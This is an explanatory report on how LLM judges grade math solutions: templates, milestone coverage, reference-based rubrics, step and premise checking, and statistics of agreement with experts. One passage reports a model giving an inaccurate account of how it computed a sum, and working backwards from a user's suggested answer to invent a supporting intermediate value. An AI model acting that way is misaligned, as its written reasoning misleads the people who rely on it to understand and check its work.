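The same solution can be divided into different numbers of steps, which can change its score. The method-neutral template for the minimum of x + 4/x had two items. The short solution above would score 10 if written as two numbered steps, but 7 if the factorisation were given its own step, making three.

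The two-step solution gets 7.0 although it omits three of the five assertions. Omissions don't affect the base score, and the cap limits the deduction for being short to 3 points. A solution that stated all five assertions in two steps would also get 7.0, so a reader can't tell from the score whether a short solution is complete.

The people who marked solutions to test this score used a different rule. They gave up to 7 points for coverage of the skeleton and 3 for the answer, and subtracted at most 1 point each for redundancy, an early error and a lack of rigour. Before adding points for the answer or deducting any for rigour, the six-step solution would get 5.6 − 1 = 4.6 points and the two-step one 2.8, which reverses the order the score gives them.

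### Scores of 14 models

Zheng and colleagues tested 14 models in late 2025. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest process score, 4.89 out of 10, followed by Doubao-Seed-1.6 with 4.78 and Qwen3-Max with 4.69. The two penalties together lowered each model's score by about 2.7 to 3.2 points. The leading scores are so close that small biases could change the order, and the judge is from the same model family as Gemini-2.5-Pro.

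The penalties also widened the gap between the models' scores, with the lowest process score about 52% below the highest. When Zheng and colleagues averaged the verdicts of a separately trained step checker without any penalties, the scores ranged only from 6.58 to 8.50. Part of this difference may come from the checker, which was a different model from the judge.

They conclude that answer-only scores can overestimate how robust a model's reasoning is, but they contrast a maximum, the best answer score of 5.8 out of 10, with an average, the mean overall score of 4.36. The models answered correctly in 996 of 2,100 attempts, so the average answer score is 4.74, only about 0.4 points above the average overall score. A flawless solution of the wrong length can lose up to 3 process points, which lowers its overall score by 2.1 points. The length penalty alone could therefore produce a gap this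 large even if every correct answer had sound reasoning.

Their more direct evidence is that 66 of the 996 correct answers (6.6%) had a process score of 3 or less. They call these "lucky guesses". Some probably are, since a solution with several invalid steps and a correct answer would score this low.

But a single rejected step can also be enough to make a solution count as a lucky guess. With a five-step reference, a solution in which the judge rejects only the first step scores at most 3.0, however many steps it has. A five-step solution gets 8 − 5 = 3.0, a six-step one gets 2.4 and a ten-step one gets 9 − 3 − 5 = 1.0. So if a solver opens with a valid idea that isn't in the skeleton and the judge rejects it, the solution counts as a lucky guess even if the judge accepts every later step.

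Zheng and colleagues give some reason to think this happens. In their study, a judge given only the final answer agreed more closely with people than one given the skeleton. They suspect it was better at recognising valid reasoning that departs from the skeleton. So some of the 66 are probably sound, but we would have to read them to know how many.

The count also misses some lucky guesses. A solver who writes two true but trivial statements and then guesses the answer could get 7.0, and one who makes the decisive error late loses less than 5 points for it. The 6.6% is lower than the false positive rates from the hand counts described earlier, which were all at least 8%. The true share of correct answers with unsound reasoning could be higher or lower than 6.6%.

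### Coverage and redundancy in MAMath-Bench

Wang, Ma and colleagues report coverage and redundancy separately for MAMath-Bench, using these formulas:

coverage = (matched milestones) / (all milestones)

redundancy = (redundant steps) / (all written steps)

The number of redundant steps is the number of written steps minus the number of milestones or the number of steps that match one, whichever is larger. If all ten steps in the solution above match part of a milestone, its redundancy is 0%. If only five match, it is 50%. This is gentler than the ReasoningMath-Plus penalty, which depends only on the number of steps.

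A program does the matching without a judge model. For each milestone, it finds the most similar written step and calculates

similarity = 0.55 × wording + 0.25 × equations + 0.10 × numbers + 0.10 × keywords

where each part ranges from 0 to 1. A milestone counts as matched if the similarity is at least 0.4. A shared equation is enough by itself, and so is moderately similar wording together with some shared numbers or keywords. The program doesn't check whether the step is justified. If a solver tried three values of x and then wrote x + 4/x ≥ 4, the lower-bound milestone would almost certainly match.

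Wang, Ma and colleagues tested ten single models and four systems in which several copies of GPT-4.1 work together. The table gives some of the results for text problems.

| System | Correct answers | Coverage | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7% | 45.9% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.7% | 30.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 41.9% | 72.5% | 69.6% |
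| MARS_COLL (several copies of GPT-4.1) | 68.5% | 85.8% | 92.2% |
| AdCo (several copies of GPT-4.1) | 57.0% | 50.6% | 20.9% |

In MARS_COLL, some copies of the model write solutions and others review them. Its coverage was almost twice that of GPT-4.1 alone, but it got fewer answers right and over 90% of its steps were redundant. For a problem with five milestones, 92.2% redundancy corresponds to about 64 steps.

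Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that the repeated reviews may have broadened the reasoning. Another explanation is that longer solutions match more milestones because they give the program more steps to choose from. The five systems with the highest coverage also had the highest redundancy. Among the ten single models, coverage correlated negatively with accuracy, at about −0.6. Both explanations could be true, but a coverage figure means little without the length of the solutions.

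A judge model might not measure redundancy any better. When Wang, Ma and colleagues inserted a needless step into each of 30 solutions, no system found more than about a third of the inserted steps, and many found around 10%, though several were very good at finding wrong calculations and repeated steps.

GPT-5.4 had the most correct answers but matched fewer than half of the milestones. Even if its wrong solutions matched none, its correct ones would have matched only about 58% on average, assuming similar numbers of milestones per problem. Where a correct solution didn't match a milestone, the model must have left it out, taken a route that didn't need it, or written it in a form the program didn't recognise.

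## Valid solutions that leave the template and bad ones that fit it

A correct solution may fail to match its template because it uses a valid method that the template's author didn't foresee. An unsound solution can also match the template closely. Both can happen even in a simple problem, such as finding the minimum of x + 4/x for positive x.

### Three solutions to one problem

Suppose that three solvers hand in the following:

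- Means: "The terms x and 4/x are positive and their product is 4. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, x + 4/x ≥ 2√4 = 4. Equality holds when x = 4/x, so x = 2 and the minimum is 4."
- Calculus: "The derivative is 1 − 4/x², which is negative for x between 0 and 2 and positive for x above 2. The expression falls until x = 2 and then rises, so its least value is 2 + 4/2 = 4."
- Equal terms: "A sum of two positive terms is least where the terms are equal. Here x = 4/x gives x = 2, where the sum is 4. So x + 4/x ≥ 4 for every positive x, and the minimum is 4."

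Final-answer matching accepts all three, but the equal-terms rule is false. For x + 4/x², the terms are equal at x = ∛4, or about 1.59, where the sum is about 3.17. The sum reaches its minimum of 3 at x = 2.

Setting the derivative of x + c/xᵏ to zero shows that the minimum is where the first term is k times the second, so the two terms are equal there only if k = 1. Replacing the 4 in x + 4/x with another positive number would therefore never expose the false rule, but changing the exponent would.

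Of the two templates described earlier, the method-bound one has three items (the inequality of means, the bound from the constant product, and the equality case x = 4/x), and the method-neutral one has two (show that 4 is a lower bound, and show that the expression attains it). A literal reading gives these marks:

| Solution | Method-bound | Method-neutral, if the judge looks only for the statements | Method-neutral, if the judge checks the arguments |
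|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Calculus | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Equal terms | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The calculus proof fails the method-bound template because it cites no inequality, mentions no product and never sets x equal to 4/x. The equal-terms solution solves x = 4/x, so it earns the third item and scores higher than the valid calculus proof. A generous judge might also give the calculus proof that item for finding x = 2, but then the two solutions would only tie.

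A judge using the method-neutral template will accept the calculus proof, but will catch the false rule only if they take "show" to require a valid argument. Every claim the equal-terms solution makes about x + 4/x itself is true. To find the fault, the judge has to notice that the only reason given for the bound holding for every positive x is a general rule, and then check whether that rule is true. The counterexample x + 4/x² shows that it is false, but the template doesn't include it. A template author could list the rule among the arguments that earn no points, but only after thinking of it or seeing a solver use it.

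### Several references and rubrics that name no method

RefGrader, the 2025 system by Mahdavi and colleagues, tries to accommodate different routes by collecting many reference solutions and, in one version, by writing rubrics that name no method. It grades olympiad solutions in five steps, each of which is a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. Grouping: The model reads forum posts about the problem, discards those that are only discussion, and lists the two to five main ideas of each solution in order. It groups solutions whose lists match and picks a short, clear one to represent each group.
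2. Matching: It lists the main ideas of the solution it has to grade and chooses the group that shares the longest run of ideas from the start.
3. Analysis: It breaks the chosen reference solution into main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Rubric design: It distributes 7 points over the main ideas or, in the milestone version, over intermediate results.
5. Grading: It looks for errors, including contradictions with the reference solution, and traces which later steps depend on them. It then awards points under the rubric.

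Grouping, analysis and rubric design don't depend on the solution under review, so the system can store their results. Only matching and grading have to run for each solution.

In the milestone version, the prompt for rubric design instructs the model to describe what a solver must prove, not how to prove it. One of its examples replaces an instruction to apply the inequality of means to certain pairs with "Establish a lower bound for the objective function". The two templates for x + 4/x differ in the same way.

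Mahdavi and colleagues tested the system on two datasets. For the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one solution to each of 90 hard problems from the 2017 to 2023 shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad. People graded these solutions from 1 to 4 and marked the errors, and the researchers converted the grades to the 7-point scale. The second dataset came from MathArena, which had 385 human-graded solutions by twelve models to problems from the 2025 international and US olympiads. Because many had scored zero, the researchers kept only about 14% of the zeros.

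| Grader | MathArena: average error | MathArena: within 1 point | Shortlist: average error | Shortlist: within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, no reference | 2.32 | 32% | 1.76 | 50% |
| Matched reference, no rubric | 2.27 | 29% | 1.58 | 51% |
| Rubric based on the reference's steps | 1.49 | 63% | 1.26 | 66% |
| Rubric weighted by how hard each idea is to find | 1.33 | 67% | 1.19 | 69% |
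| Rubric based on milestones | 1.26 | 63% | 1.20 | 68% |

A grader that gave every MathArena solution the average mark would have an average error of 1.87 points, and the single call's error was larger than that. The rubrics did clearly better, and most of their advantage came from incomplete solutions. The single call almost never gave a mark below 3, even to solutions that had made no progress. Still, every version of the grader could distinguish complete MathArena solutions from incomplete ones fairly well.

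These averages don't show how well RefGrader handles a solution that resembles none of the references, because Mahdavi and colleagues did not report separate results for such solutions. The prompt for the matching step also requires the model to name one of the existing groups, so a new kind of solution goes to whichever group looks closest. If the forum had only proofs of x + 4/x ≥ 4 by the AM-GM inequality and by completing the square, the system would grade the calculus proof with a rubric made for one of them.

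More references make such a mismatch less likely but can't rule it out. Rubrics that name no method help only when different solutions share the same intermediate results. The experts who criticised Ma and colleagues' model-written schemes for following the official proof thought the model could not anticipate other strategies without explicit examples.

### Judging an unfamiliar solution on its merits

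When no reference fits, the remaining option is to tell the judge to use its own judgment. RefGrader's version without a rubric prompts the judge to assess reasoning that diverges from the reference "strictly on its own merits". As the table shows, this version hardly improved on a single call for the MathArena solutions. The judge also received a reference solution, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, but the two together clearly did not replace a rubric.

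Other projects keep the rubric and ask the judge to match different methods to it. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, instructs its judge to map the steps of a different valid method to checkpoints with the "same logical role". This is easy enough for a complete proof, which must have met every checkpoint somehow. A judge who accepts the calculus proof can award all three items of the method-bound template without deciding which line corresponds to the constant product.

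Translation is much harder for an incomplete solution. Suppose a solver finds that the derivative of x + 4/x is zero at x = 2 and stops there, without showing that this point is a minimum. The method-bound template gives no point value for this work. Under RefGrader's grading prompt for the rubric versions, an incomplete alternative to a main step earns nothing, even if its central idea is correct. The calculus solver would then get no points for the derivative, while a solver who cited the inequality of means and miscalculated the product could still earn the first item. The rule stops a judge from rewarding vague ideas, but it scores equal progress differently depending on the method.

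The same prompt also requires an alternative step to provide an equivalent insight into the problem's structure. This is a sensible way to assign partial credit, but it could count against a proof that avoids the difficulty, because a valid proof doesn't need an equivalent of every idea in the reference.

Ma and colleagues gave judges a marking scheme and a reference solution, along with either a flexible instruction that allowed credit for valid alternatives or a strict one to penalise any deviation from the scheme. The flexible instruction produced a lower average error for o3, the strongest judge (0.96 points against 1.10). The strict instruction produced lower errors for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.23 against 1.34) and o4-mini (1.27 against 1.37). The researchers concluded that strong models can reliably map one derivation onto another, while weaker ones need firmer guidance to avoid giving too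 much credit.

Their other measurements suggest that the strict instruction succeeded by offsetting the weaker judges' generosity, without improving their ability to tell good solutions from bad ones. It lowered the marks of all three judges by roughly a third of a point on average. This helped Gemini and o4-mini, which had been too generous, and hurt o3, which had not. Under the strict instruction, all three judges also agreed less with the experts about which of a problem's solutions were better.

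These instructions depend so much on the judge because they make it rely on its own mathematical ability. A template lets a judge recognise a correct result without deriving it. When a solution departs from the template, the judge has to determine whether an unfamiliar argument works, which can be as hard as solving the problem. Mahdavi and colleagues add that a model may be able to solve a problem one way and still be unable to assess partial progress along another. Ma and colleagues found that, without a reference or marking scheme, o3 overmarked solutions by 1.4 points on average on problems it couldn't solve itself.

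Human graders face the same difficulty. How well an instruction to be flexible works depends on the person or model applying it. *QEDBENCH*, which also asked its experts to be flexible, assigned each problem to people who had published in its field. Where possible, two of them marked each problem independently, and a third settled disagreements.

Judges can also trust a reference too much. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, a 2026 study, researchers gave judges a deliberately false reference solution. In a cluster of cases, the judges gave almost no marks to correct answers because they differed from it, so a student who had solved the problem correctly could fail. The judges still ranked the answers fairly well. Claude's rank correlation with human marks was 0.719 with the false solution and 0.885 with the correct one.

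A similar failure could happen by accident in mathematics. The printed reference solution for the number puzzle in ReasoningMath-Plus gives 14 as the highest score, although 15 is possible. RefGrader's rules treat a contradiction with the reference as proof that the solution is wrong, so a solver who found the expression worth 15 would lose marks for a correct answer. Treating a contradiction as a reason to check both solutions would be safer.

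### Milestones stated but not derived

A solution can match a template too easily. The following text contains both milestones of the method-neutral template for x + 4/x:

> For every positive x, x + 4/x ≥ 4. At x = 2 the expression equals 4. So the minimum is 4.

The second sentence is easy to verify, but the first is stated without an argument. A grader that measures coverage checks only whether each milestone appears in the text, not whether the statements follow from one another.

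Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, state these links precisely for an AI agent that works on research problems in optimisation. If the supporting claims are m₁ to mₖ and ⊢ means "is enough to prove", a reviewer has to make two checks:

assumptions, known results, m₁, …, mᵢ₋₁ ⊢ mᵢ, for every i from 1 to k

assumptions, known results, m₁, …, mₖ ⊢ conclusion

A good template settles the second check in advance, because its milestones together suffice for the answer. But each solver may reach a milestone in a different way, so a grader has to repeat the first check for every solution, including the steps between the milestones.

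Miao and colleagues apply this idea in their own benchmark, which has 331 hidden checkpoints for 51 published results. A proof may bypass a checkpoint by taking another route, but it counts as complete only if every inference it makes is justified. Their agent had an overall score of 75.16 for progress on the checkpoints, yet completed only 20 of the 51 proofs.

Using a known result also requires checking that its conditions hold. In one of Miao and colleagues' examples, the agent proves a bound on a function's curvature that is valid only near a minimum. Before using the bound to analyse an algorithm, it has to show that the algorithm stays in that region. The equal-terms rule, a simpler case, becomes a true theorem if one adds the conditions that the product of the terms is constant and that the terms can be equal. A judge who silently supplies these conditions will accept the solution,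 although the solver neither stated nor checked them.

Ma and colleagues' grader, which had both a marking scheme and reference solutions, sometimes gave high marks to solutions whose sections and lemmas mirrored the marking scheme but whose central claim was false. They found this in a manual review of cases where the grader had differed substantially from the experts. On a 2025 olympiad problem, o3 made several correct manipulations, then rewrote a key condition incorrectly and claimed that a whole range of values satisfied it. In another solution, DeepSeek-R1 asserted that a function was never negative, although there were simple counterexamples. The grader treated this as a missing justification and gave partial credit, even though the whole argument depended on the false claim.

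The missing-justification label is appropriate when the claim is true and a reader could supply the proof, but much too lenient when the claim is false. Under *QED-Nano*'s prompt, the judge should credit intermediate claims only if the proof justifies them, and give "conservative partial credit" for plausible steps with too little support. This is a good rule, but false claims may also receive partial credit if they seem plausible to the judge, as those in Ma and colleagues' examples evidently did.

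### Checking the links

One way to make a judge examine the links between steps is to have it check each step against only the earlier steps that step uses. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls these earlier steps premises. Like the dependencies in *DAG-Math*, they should be the smallest set the step needs, but here a language model identifies them in the finished solution. The model then checks each step on its own for mathematical errors and against its premises for logical consistency. Finally, a program follows the links to find steps that are valid in themselves but rest on an earlier error.

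The equal-terms solution would break down as follows:

| Step | Premises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A sum of two positive terms is least where they are equal | None | False |
| 2. The terms x and 4/x are equal at x = 2, where the sum is 4 | The question | Correct |
| 3. So x + 4/x ≥ 4 for every positive x | Steps 1 and 2 | Follows from its premises, but one of them is false |

This breakdown shows that the lower bound depends entirely on an unproved rule. The judge still needs to know enough mathematics to recognise that the rule is false. But it no longer has to find the weak point in a long text, and the correct answer further down can't distract it.

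In tests on school and competition problems, checking steps against their premises raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. The tests used models from 2024, so the gain may be smaller for newer ones that read long solutions well. On MATH problems, Llama 3.1 70B found 96.8% of the premises, although about 30% of the steps it listed were not premises. Extra premises distract the checker a little, but a missing one can make a valid step look unjustified. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) used GPT-5 to find premises for a tool that helps people diagnose errors in a model's reasoning.

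Work by Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggests that a judge may overlook an error in a long proof even if it has the knowledge to recognise it, which is another reason to examine inferences one at a time. In their study, models wrote proofs in a simple formal language that a program could check. The models often wrote invalid inferences that they rejected when they saw them in isolation. These were problems in abstract logic, so the result may not carry over fully to ordinary mathematics.

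In training, Xie and colleagues used the step numbers that their judge attaches to rubric items, so that a wrong step would not earn the same reward as a correct one in the same solution. On the 2025 AIME, 46.7% of attempts then had a correct answer and no wrong steps, compared with 34.5% after training on a single rubric score. However, the judge can link an item to a step without checking the inference. If no rubric item concerns the equal-terms rule, the judge may never examine it.

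Checking every link can make a grader too demanding. Ma and colleagues' grader sometimes treated long stretches of a proof as unproved because the solver had omitted a trivial step. In a valid coordinate proof of a 2023 US olympiad problem, one mislabelled point led it to reject all the later relations between angles and lines. A grader therefore has to decide which gaps a competent reader can fill, such as the omitted differentiation of 4/x in the calculus proof above, and that decision again requires mathematical judgment.

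### The written solution and the model's own reasoning

Even a perfect check of the links would cover only the written solution, which may not reflect how the model found its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which soundly justifies the answer but doesn't accurately describe the computation.

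In another case, a user proposed an answer to a calculation that the model could not carry out. The model worked backwards from that answer and wrote down an intermediate value that would lead to it. Such a value could look like a milestone reached by actual calculation, and a template would count it as one if it happened to be correct.

Xie and colleagues call their measure of correct answers with no wrong steps the "Faithful Reasoning Rate". The name can mislead, because the rate measures whether the written steps are correct, not whether they caused the answer.

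Outside graders often can't read the longer reasoning that a model produces before its solution, either. Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) that a smaller model would summarize lengthy thought processes. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models from the same year, developers could get summaries but not the raw reasoning. A summary can leave out a guess, a failed attempt or where the answer first appeared. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 provide the full text, but the addition example shows that a model's own account can be wrong even when nothing is withheld.

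A valid proof is still valid if it began with a lucky guess, and mathematicians also leave their false starts out of the arguments they publish. But how the model found its solution matters when someone uses the score to predict how it will do on other problems. Asking it for the minimum of x + 4/x² as well would then reveal more than reading the first solution more closely, because the model could have built that solution around a remembered answer.

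## Testing the grader against expert marks

Researchers measure how often a template grader accepts unsound solutions or rejects sound ones by comparing its marks with experts' marks on a sample of solutions. The result depends on which solutions are in the sample, how well the experts agree with each other, and which measure of agreement the researchers report.

### Setting up the comparison

A good test has five steps:

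1. Draw solutions from the systems that the grader will have to mark, covering many problems and the full range of quality.
2. Have two experts mark each solution with the same template. Neither should see the other's marks or the grader's, or know which system wrote the solution.
3. Measure how often the experts agree, then settle their disagreements, for example by asking a third expert.
4. Use one part of the sample to choose the grader's model, prompt and settings.
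5. Run the finished grader several times on the other part and compare its marks with the experts'.

Some researchers replace the first step by planting errors. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and edited in mistakes that matched point deductions in the marking scheme. This let them control the type and severity of the errors, but planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

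The third step sets a standard for the grader. On Ospanov and colleagues' 48 solutions, two experts gave the same mark out of 7 only 58% of the time, but their marks were within one point of each other 85% of the time. A grader that matched one expert's marks 58% of the time would agree with that expert as often as the other expert did.

The last two steps guard against lucky results. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, chose judge models on one sample of 200 olympiad proofs and tested them on another 200. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, agreed with the experts' pass or fail decisions on 87.5% of the test sample in its first run, but on only 82.9% in the worst of its four runs. GPT-OSS-120B led the first comparison, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better on the full set of 1,000 proofs. Solutions to the same problem tend to go wrong in similar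 ways, so 200 solutions to 30 problems give less information than 200 solutions to 200 problems. Grayzel checked the results by resampling whole problems instead of single solutions.

### Measures of agreement

If e is the experts' mark for a solution and g is the grader's, the common measures are:

- Exact agreement: the share of solutions for which g = e.
- Mean squared error: the average of (g − e)². One error of 4 points counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 point.
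- Bias: the average of g − e, which is positive for a lenient grader.
- Correlation: Σ(e − ē)(g − ḡ) / √(Σ(e − ē)² · Σ(g − ḡ)²), where ē and ḡ are the average marks. It equals 1 when the grader's marks rise in a straight line with the experts'.
- Chance-corrected agreement, usually Cohen's kappa: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is useful when most solutions get the same verdict. In Grayzel's test sample, the experts passed 57 of the 200 proofs (at least 6 points out of 7). A program that marked every proof as a fail would agree with the experts on the other 143, or 71.5%. But chance agreement for this program is also 71.5%, so its kappa is 0. For GPT-OSS-120B, chance agreement was about 56%, so agreement of 87.5% gives a kappa of (0.875 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.72.

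For marks on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between the grader's and experts' marks to the mean squared difference expected if those marks were paired at random.

A grader's marks can correlate highly with the experts' marks even if the grader is consistently too lenient. Suppose the experts give seven solutions 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5 points. Grader A gives every solution 2 points more than the experts do. Grader B matches the experts except on the last solution, which it gives 1 point instead of 5.

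| | Exact agreement | Mean squared error | Bias | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0% | 4.0 | +2.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Grader B | 86% | 2.3 | −0.6 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Grader A's marks correlate perfectly with the experts' marks, but each one is 2 points too high. If 6 points is a pass, Grader A passes two solutions that the experts failed. It still ranks the solutions correctly, and anyone who knew about its leniency could subtract 2 points from each mark. Grader B's mistake can't be corrected this way. Weighted kappa is the same for both graders, so a report should also include at least the bias and exact agreement.

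Real judges are rarely lenient by a constant amount. *QEDBENCH* compared seven judges with experts on university-level proofs, using a scale from 0 to 1. On average, Llama 4 Maverick marked combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high, and Grok 4 marked complex analysis proofs 0.15 too low. GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest judge overall. Its marks had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' marks, but it passed 38% of the proofs they had failed.

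Pass rates can be even more misleading, because wrongly accepted proofs offset wrongly rejected ones. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, the closest of any judge to the experts' 67.7%, but it accepted 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and rejected 12.3% of those they passed.

### From flags to an estimate

The same arithmetic affects estimates of how often correct answers rest on unsound reasoning. Suppose 1,000 solutions have correct answers and 10% of them are unsound. A grader flags 80% of the unsound solutions but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

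| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The grader flags 17% of the solutions, although only 10% are unsound, and just 80 of its 170 flags (47%) are right. Of the solutions it doesn't flag, 97.6% are sound. The grader could be a good filter for training data, but its flag alone would be a poor reason to reject a solution.

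If half of the solutions were unsound, the same grader would flag 45% of them all, and 89% of its flags would be correct. It overestimates the unsound share when the true share is below one third and underestimates it when the true share is higher. The measured difference between two models would therefore be smaller than the true difference.

Anyone who knows the error rates can undo this distortion. If u is the true unsound share, the flagged share f is

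f = sensitivity × u + (1 − specificity) × (1 − u)

where sensitivity is the share of unsound solutions that the grader flags and specificity is the share of sound ones that it leaves unflagged. Solving for u gives

u = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.17 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.07/0.7, or 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and provides a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the error rates.

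That uncertainty can be large. If experts had measured the grader's error rates on 50 unsound and 50 sound solutions, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95% interval from 0% to about 20% for the unsound share. The experts could get a more precise estimate without an automatic grader by reading 100 randomly chosen correct answers and counting the unsound ones. If they found 10, a standard calculation would give an interval of about 6% to 17%. This would also take less work, because if 10% of correct answers are unsound, the experts would have to read about 500 to find the 50 unsound ones needed to measure the error rates.

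Lee and colleagues found that the corrected estimate is more precise than expert marking alone only for some combinations of accuracy and error rates. They suggest marking a small pilot set first, then marking more of whichever kind of solution would narrow the interval most. In the example, these would mainly be sound solutions, because mistaken flags on sound work cause most of the uncertainty.

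The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. Llama 4 Maverick's sum is close to 1. It passed about 75% of the proofs that the experts failed and, judging from its overall pass rate, about 98% of those they passed. This makes the correction's denominator about 0.23, so an error of one percentage point in the raw pass rate becomes more than four points after correction.

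Using one set of error rates for several models also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on each model's solutions. The correction still works if one model writes more unsound solutions than another, but not if one model's mistakes are harder to notice.

### Student answers in RealMath-Eval

*RealMath-Eval* shows how much a judge's errors can depend on who wrote the solutions. It contains 224 answers from high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. Experts marked them with step-wise rubrics, which add to the score for each correct stage of the solution. A second expert marked 50 of the answers blind. The two sets of marks matched exactly on 82% of these answers and differed by one point on the rest, so the mean squared error between them was 0.18.

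For comparison, the researchers had various language models answer the same problems in the role of a student, and experts marked these 224 solutions in the same way. Four judge models then graded both sets of solutions using the reference answers and rubrics.

| Judge | Exact agreement, students | Exact agreement, models | Mean squared error, students | Mean squared error, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
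| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 2.67 | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 2.96 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 5.28 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 7.57 | 7.12 |

The best judge matched the experts on only 38% of the student answers, less than half the rate at which the experts matched each other. Even with a sample of only 50 answers, the experts' true agreement rate is unlikely to be below about 69%. Every judge did better on model-written solutions. A difference in quality probably doesn't explain this, because the two sets had similar shares of weak, middling and strong work.

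To see what went wrong, the researchers examined 64 student answers for which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least 2 points. A model proposed a cause for each disagreement and experts corrected the labels:

- In 26 cases, the judge and the expert disagreed about how much an error should cost.
- In 20, the judge was too lenient about a gap in the logic.
- In 18, the student had skipped steps or presented the work in a way that the rubric penalised.

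None of the 64 was mainly a dispute over an unfamiliar but valid method, a cause for which the researchers had a separate category.

In one case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The expert gave 2 points out of 14 because the rest of the work was about the wrong function. Gemini identified the mistake but gave 11 points, crediting the later steps as follow-through. It also found that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the correct one, −½, on the given interval.

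In another example, the student had to show that a sequence was geometric. The student found the right starting value from the first three terms but never proved that the pattern continued, and later left the first term out of a sum. Gemini identified both faults but gave 10 points out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

Better error detection wouldn't have changed either mark much, because the judge identified the errors but deducted a different number of marks for them than the expert did. Examiners also disagree about how much to deduct, so a template that lists the deduction for each kind of error might help more than a stronger judge.

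The researchers' remedies had little effect. Asking Gemini to verify every step before scoring lowered its exact agreement from 37.7% to 35.3%. Showing it one strong and one weak marked answer to the same problem raised the figure to 38.3%. The researchers also rewrote 72 badly misjudged answers in textbook style without changing the mathematics, and the judge was still off by at least 2 points on 89% of them.

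They suspect that students' mistakes are less familiar to the judges. The steps in students' faulty passages were much harder for a small language model to predict than those in model-written ones. This fits the results but doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the wrong marks.

### Proofs by models in IMO-Bench

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, reached a much more favourable result with IMO-Bench, a set of three benchmarks from Google DeepMind. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad problems with short answers. IMO-ProofBench has 60 problems that require full proofs, half in a basic set and half in an advanced one. IMO-GradingBench has 1,000 expert-marked, model-written solutions to the advanced problems. The proofs in Grayzel's test come from this last benchmark.

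The answer problems are hard to guess. Where a contest asked whether some positive integer with a certain property exists, for example, the benchmark asks for the smallest one. Models still did far better on answers than on proofs:

| Model | Correct answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
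| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

Experts marked the proofs, and each score is the share of available points earned. DeepSeek R1 dropped from 60.8% on the answer problems to 29.0% on the basic proofs. This drop is hard to explain by difficulty alone, because the basic proofs go only up to medium olympiad difficulty, while the answer problems include hard ones, and proofs can earn partial credit. The gap isn't a false positive rate, though, because the problems differ. The ranking also changes, with Grok 4 ahead of GPT-5 on answers but behind it on both sets of proofs.

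One basic problem is to find all strictly increasing functions g from the real numbers onto the real numbers such that g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried g(x) = ax + b, found a = 5 and b = 0, and declared g(x) = 5x the only solution. The answer is right, but o3 ruled out only other linear functions. Luong and colleagues say such a solution would earn few or no points in a contest.

The proofs also have an automatic grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which receives the problem, a reference solution and marking guidelines, and gives 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its average scores for 14 models had a correlation of 0.96 with the experts' averages on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

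### Why the two studies look so different

Agreement on 38% of answers and a correlation of 0.96 can both be accurate because the studies differ in population, scale and unit of comparison.

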